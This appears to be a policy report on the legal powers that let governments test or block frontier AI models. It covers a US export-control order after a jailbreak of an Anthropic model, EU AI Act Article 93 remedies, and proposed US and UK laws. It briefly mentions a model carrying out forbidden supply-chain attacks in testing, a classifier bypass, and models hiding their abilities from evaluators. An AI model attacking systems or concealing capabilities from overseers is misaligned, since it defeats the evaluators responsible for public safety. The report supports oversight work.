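The government had learned that Amazon's researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless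 coding requests more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order was out of proportion to the finding. But the government may have been reacting to more than the jailbreak. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns. Anthropic had also clashed with the administration earlier in the year by refusing some military uses of its models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision was about security and how much was political.

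The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law, using a power it had never used before, according to an expert cited by Reuters. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers normally use these models remotely and export rules don't control remote access. Anthropic complied at once, so no court had to decide whether the order was lawful before the government lifted it.

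Afterwards, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers, and a share of its computing power. It also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
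- how easily other people can find it

A shared scale like this would help a government decide when a finding justifies taking a model away from its users. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, if weaker models really could do the same.

### Measures under Article 93

EU law sets out in advance what the Commission may do with a finding. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The table also includes two other options, binding commitments and interim measures.

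| Route | What it allows | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Article 93(1)(a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | A failure to meet those duties |
| Article 93(1)(b) | Measures to reduce a risk | An Article 92 evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | No specific condition |
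| Article 93(3) | Making a provider's own promises binding | An offer by the provider of a systemic-risk model during a structured dialogue |
| Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 | Urgent interim measures, including blocking a release | A risk of serious damage and apparent breach of the Act |

Article 93(1)(a) covers the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53 and the duty in Article 54 to appoint a representative in the EU, but not the safety duties in Article 55. If a provider never tested its model for hacking ability, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but it couldn't use Article 93(1)(a) to tell it to run the tests.

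To demand better safeguards, the Commission would have to use Article 93(1)(b), which requires it to have carried out its own evaluation under Article 92. UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carries out forbidden supply-chain attacks could give the Commission a reason to begin that evaluation but could not replace it, however strong the evidence. The Commission could request mitigation only if its own evaluation also raised serious concern. No such evaluation is publicly known, so the Commission has probably not used Article 93(1)(b) yet.

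Article 93 sets a lower bar for taking a model off the market than for requiring a better filter, because Article 93(1)(c) mentions neither an evaluation nor a serious concern. But EU courts require the Commission to act proportionately, so it would have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. Withdrawing a leading model without testing it first would be risky for the Commission.

An order of this kind would work well against a model that the provider runs on its own servers, because the provider can cut off European customers. It would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It would also cover only the EU market, so the provider could keep selling the model elsewhere.

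### Binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company might promise to limit its hacking features to vetted customers until it has fixed a jailbreak.

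Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without the Commission formally finding that the company broke the law. Under such a deal, the Commission can get an enforceable promise without having to prove a breach, and the provider can get some say over the remedy.

Article 93(3) doesn't require an evaluation to precede commitments, so they are especially useful while the European Commission is still building its capacity to test models. But a provider that has little fear of an evaluation may offer very little. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

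Anthropic's promises to the US government after the Fable 5 episode have no comparable legal force. If Anthropic gave CAISI less computing power than it had suggested, CAISI could complain but could not fine the company.

### Urgent orders

Testing a model and negotiating over it can take months, so the implementing regulation also allows interim measures. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can act urgently when a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can stop a provider from putting the model on the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight.

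This power requires an apparent breach of the Act, but not an Article 92 evaluation. If a company followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission created this power in an implementing regulation based on two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for cases that may lead to a fine. Neither Article 93 nor the Act's list of finable conduct mentions interim measures. The main regulation in competition law, by contrast, expressly gives the Commission this power. A court might accept that urgent orders are part of running a case, but the Commission would be safer using Article 93 when it has time.

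### The provider's right to answer

The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining it, but not before every Article 93 request. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, however, the Commission must normally hear a company before taking a decision that harms it. A provider facing withdrawal of its model should therefore get a chance to respond, though it may have only a few days in an emergency.

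In a fining case, the provider's written answer can run to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can see the documents cited against it, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the full file, but they can't work for the provider or pass on what they read. If the Commission relies on a rival's test results, these experts can check the method without the provider learning the rival's secrets.

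The provider could probably ask the General Court to annul a binding measure, as it could with an access decision, and to suspend it in the meantime. The Commission generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and a court case pauses it.

These safeguards slow the Commission down, but Anthropic would have benefited from similar ones in June, when the American order took effect the same day the administration contacted the company.

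### Who may see the results

CAISI and UK AISI can publish only what their agreements with developers allow, and the relevant terms are mostly secret. The published British memoranda don't make clear what can be released. Both bodies have released detailed results for some models, so developers don't always require secrecy.

The limits on what the Commission can disclose are set out in published law. Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to respect public and national security interests. The Commission can still issue warnings. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can also disclose information that a company calls confidential if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must give the company at least a week to object. Neither Article 92 nor Article 93 requires the Commission to publish an evaluation, so a European finding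 could stay as private as an American one.

Sharing results between governments is harder to assess. CAISI and UK AISI published joint reports in 2024, and both had access to Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, so developers have evidently accepted some cooperation between them. Nobody has said publicly whether either body may give the AI Office results from testing an unreleased model.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that protects it adequately. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so even with such an arrangement, it is unclear whether the Commission could send them the confidential results of its own tests. The simplest solution would be to ask the developer to consent.

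## Choosing a legal basis: the arguments and the proposals

British ministers and the Trump administration have generally preferred voluntary agreements. A growing group in Congress wants compulsory testing, as does Anthropic, on certain conditions. Both sides can point to a failure in 2026. In June, an improvised American order took two models away from all their users, and in September, UK AISI lost voluntary access to a leading model.

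### The case for agreements

An agreement can start as soon as both sides want it. The US AISI signed its first memoranda ten months after the executive order that led to its creation. The AI Act entered into force in the month of that signing, but the Commission's powers over model providers began only two years later. By then, the American and British institutes had tested several generations of unreleased models.

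Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defended this approach in August 2026. He called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and put public safety ahead of "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. A month later, the White House asked American developers to hold back their new models, and Britain had no legal means of responding.

Narayan's side can reply that a British law would not have helped much, because it could not have lifted the American restrictions. That is right about Mythos 5.1, but the argument doesn't apply to a company that refuses for its own reasons.

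Another argument for agreements is that companies speak more freely when nobody can fine them for what they say, as when OpenAI disclosed internal incidents to METR. But a company that volunteers information also chooses what to leave out, and the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. A legislature can get some candor and some completeness by separating the people who hear about mistakes from the people who punish them. In American aviation, for example, pilots report their errors to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use those reports to punish them.

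Agreements also cover unreleased models without any dispute over whether a developer has placed them on a market. This is a good argument against the wording of the AI Act but a weak one against statutes in general, because a legislature can pass a law that covers internal models, as one of the American drafts described below would do.

Agreements have also kept evaluators out of court, though companies may value this less than one would expect. Anthropic lost two products without a hearing under the export-control order of June 2026, which gave it good reason to want clear rules and court review. It said afterward that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

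Evaluation methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework would require severe-risk evaluations and outside audits that rely on methods "that do not yet exist". This objection is too strong for hacking, where UK AISI has usable tests, but about right for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities. The immaturity of the methods is a reason not to write particular tests or pass marks into a statute. A law can still require access and leave the choice of test to the evaluator, as Article 92 of the AI Act does.

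### The case for statutory powers

The simplest argument for a statute is that it makes it illegal for a developer to turn the evaluator away. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to safety arrangements that depend on which chief executive is in charge and whom they choose to brief. She compares AI with medicine, where drug companies have to run clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules.

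A legal power doesn't guarantee access to a model. The company can go to court, its home government can object, or the evaluator can lack the staff to run the test. The Commission has had its power since August and is not known to have used it to order access. Supporters can fairly answer that four months is a short time, and that a statute at least allows a refusal to be penalised.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, makes a different argument based on competition. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his view that there is "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary rules to last. A company that delays a launch for testing falls behind one that doesn't, and only a rule that binds both removes the disadvantage. The American agreements leave this problem unsolved, since Meta is not among the five developers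 known to have signed.

The usual objection is that a rule covering every company burdens small ones most, so most proposals cover only the biggest. Anthropic's framework, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Those thresholds exempt start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

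Supporters of a statute also expect it to outlast the government that passed it. CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so a commerce secretary could rename it and change its job. The draft act, published in June 2026, would write the center into law and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its current allocation. The center would evaluate models and write voluntary standards. Congress could therefore make the evaluator permanent without giving it any power over developers, and such a law might be easier to pass.

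American experience complicates this argument. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the compulsory reporting rule that his predecessor had created by executive order, while the voluntary memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic survived. Compulsory powers outlast an agreement only if the legislature has enacted them. Even then, a hostile government can leave the law in place and cut its enforcement budget.

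A statute can also punish false answers, though the expected-fine calculation in the section on verification suggests that the evaluator's chance of catching them limits how well this works.

### An agreement with a power behind it

Many people who favour statutory powers don't want evaluators to use them often. They expect a company to offer better terms when it knows an order may follow, because it will compare those terms with what the order would impose. The European Commission takes this approach, calling informal dialogue its first tool of choice. Narayan made a mild version of the same threat when he told Reuters that Britain would consider compulsory testing if it came to seem useful.

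The European evidence that statutory powers help officials obtain documents is fairly good. Before August 2026, some companies had not answered the AI Office's informal questions about copyright. Every company replied after the formal requests, though some might have answered a second informal request.

For access to models the evidence is much weaker, because the new powers probably didn't secure ENISA's access to Mythos 5.

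Christoph sees a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and following up. If he is right, the AI Office can hold off on fines as long as it is seen reading the replies and acting on them.

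The United States unintentionally tested the same idea in June 2026. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, another developer previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The company called this a "short-term step". Anthropic promised more early access once the controls were gone. Fear of another order probably influenced both decisions. But Congress never approved the use of export controls for this purpose, and companies had no way to know what would satisfy the government.

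A statutory power could also reduce voluntary access. Developers give UK AISI far more than they promise in their published memoranda, and a company with a list of what it must provide by law might start to give only what is on the list. No country has yet given a well-established evaluator a new legal power, so there is no direct evidence on this. The risk seems worth taking if the law leaves voluntary testing in place and the evaluator keeps offering help that developers want.

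### Compulsory powers outside the EU

Some officials in the United States and Britain already have some power to compel AI companies, but almost none can make a company hand over a model for testing.

| Route | Documents or answers | Model access | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule (Commerce Department) | Yes | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Yes, for the commission's own use | No clear power | Under way |
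| California's frontier law | Incident reports and risk summaries | No | In force |
| New York's frontier law | Incident reports and safety plans | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier law | Probably similar disclosures | None known | Passed in 2026 |
| US export controls (Commerce Department) | No | No, but they can restrict release | Used in June 2026 |
| UK data protection law (Information Commissioner) | Yes, about personal data | Limited inspection | Regulator monitoring |
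| White House accord | No | No | Voluntary |

The reporting rule came from President Biden's 2023 executive order and relied on the Defense Production Act. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights and what its safety tests found. The department proposed to make these reports quarterly but never finished the regulation. The rule did not give officials access to models, so the US AISI still had to negotiate for it.

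An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can order companies to produce documents and answer questions under oath, but it has no clear power to make them run a model for outside testers. It may generally share confidential material only with other law enforcement agencies. CAISSI, the successor to CAISI, isn't a law enforcement agency, so it probably won't see the companies' answers.

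California's law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. A state official could therefore learn that a company had found a danger in an unreleased model, but could not use the law to test the model.

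New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar pattern, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All three may matter less if Congress acts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a federal bill, as first written, would have replaced their safety rules with national ones.

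Export controls are the most forceful power on the list but the least suited to evaluation. In its June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about the risk of technology reaching foreign military intelligence services. The department could stop Anthropic from supplying the models abroad, but the letter gave CAISI no right to examine them. Existing authorities are plainly inadequate for finding out what a model can do, though President Trump maintains that they are sufficient, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

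Britain's Information Commissioner can demand information from companies and inspect how they handle personal data. The Commissioner's office told Reuters in August that it was monitoring the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its powers might help if an agent stole customer records, but they don't cover whether a model can design an exploit.

The White House accord of September 2026 involves no compulsion, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies' auditors will report to the companies' boards. An auditor may learn a great deal about a model, but the accord gives government evaluators no right to ask what the auditor found. If a company misses the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor, the government can complain publicly or use some unrelated power against the company.

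### Bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed any law requiring developers to submit models for testing, although it had many proposals to consider.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government, by withholding approval | New Senate bill |
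| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Commerce Department | Revised without its original Republican co-author |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Government, if a developer ignores NSA recommendations | Introduced 10 November, in committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Government, if a developer doesn't take part | Announced in 2025, not enacted |
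| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three newest bills. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. It is a serious problem, but a testing body could use much of that time to hire staff and build the secure facilities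 it needs.

Schiff's MONITOR Act and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks such organisations can help developers but can't replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his alternative, the American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, extendable by another 30, and the company could release it if the government missed its deadline.

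Gottheimer is probably right about tests that use classified knowledge. For other tests, private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have more experience than most agencies. The difficulty is who pays them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

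The 2025 bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require the most material. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to supply code, training data, weights and details of a model's architecture on request, and face daily fines for violations. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a looser framework in October 2026. It would require developers to give government and independent testers whatever access the testers need to assess risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

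The sharpest disagreement is over who may stop a release. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that a model was likely to cause a disaster soon, one that would do more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend the model, so the draft would also protect Anthropic from a repeat of June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

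Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his outline for legislation includes safety testing, with the government able to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies. Critics such as the Democratic congressman Greg Casar want a ban on superintelligent AI instead.

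Senate leaders had been negotiating their own bill in September. It would have let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, and would have given federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a model. The leaders left for the election without an agreement.

The November elections made a law more likely but not certain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls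 their scope and timing uncertain. A law that funds CAISSI and makes it permanent looks more likely in 2027 than one that lets it demand models.

### Proposals in Britain

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but had not published a bill after a year in government. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reports 2025 polling in which three-quarters of the public supported statutory powers for the AI institute.

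In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with AI's threat to human rights generally, a much wider subject than testing advanced models. The committee can't make ministers legislate, and the government had not introduced such a bill by December.

The same month, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence and let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Its second reading was due on 13 November, but the bill lacked government support, without which private members' bills rarely pass, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

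The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a more promising route because it is already in the House of Lords. On 12 October Narayan announced plans to amend it to require organisations to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro that even this duty might apply only to "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. Ministers have since proposed the inspection clause that Smith reported. That clause is the only current government-backed British proposal that would give officials a right to test a model, and Parliament had not passed it by 4 December.

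Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". A testing power limited to a few very large developers would hardly fit that description. Britain's bigger problem is that most of those developers are American. The new clause would need to cover models that Anthropic or OpenAI has not yet offered in Britain, or it would have the same weakness as the AI Act.

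### A drafting checklist

A legislator writing a testing power, or an agency negotiating an agreement, has to settle the same eight points.

1. Trigger: allow a routine test of every new covered model, and a further test after an incident or a credible warning. Don't require a suspected breach first. Check the definition of an incident against real cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns, excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model.

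2. Models covered: name internal models, early checkpoints and later versions explicitly. A computing threshold is easy to check but goes out of date, so let the agency change it. Be careful with revenue. The Kill Switch Act would cover a commercial system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which could exclude a new system in its most uncertain months.

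3. Depth of access: list a minimum, including the version customers get, a safeguards-off version, reasoning traces and time with the company's engineers. Then add a general duty to provide whatever else the test needs. A general duty alone, as in Cantwell's framework, invites an argument about what is necessary while the launch date approaches.

4. Deadline: start the clock when the evaluator has working access. The hacking evaluation in the earlier example needs ten working days to arrange and 14 days to run, or about 28 calendar days. Under a 30-day limit that began with the request, the evaluator would have two days to analyse the results. If the company may release the model once time runs out, any delay it causes should stop the clock.

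5. Confidentiality: protect weights, trade secrets and the evaluator's questions, and say which other agencies and foreign evaluators may see the results. Require a published summary, with dangerous details removed. Consider a rule that the government can't fine a company solely on the basis of an incident it reported promptly and voluntarily.

6. Penalty: make refusing access at least as expensive as the breach it might conceal, and add a daily amount for delay. The Kill Switch Act's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day comes to $730 million a year, which is less than 2% of turnover for a company that takes in $40 billion. An agreement can't impose a fine, but it can require notice before either side leaves.

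7. Capacity: fund staff, computing and secure test environments before the power begins. An evaluator that has to spend the first three weeks of a 30-day test building its network will learn very little.

8. Appeal: give the company a quick hearing before an independent court. An access order should normally stay in force during the appeal, because a test that comes after release is worth much less. A decision to block a release does more harm if it is wrong, so a judge should review it within days and see the technical evidence.
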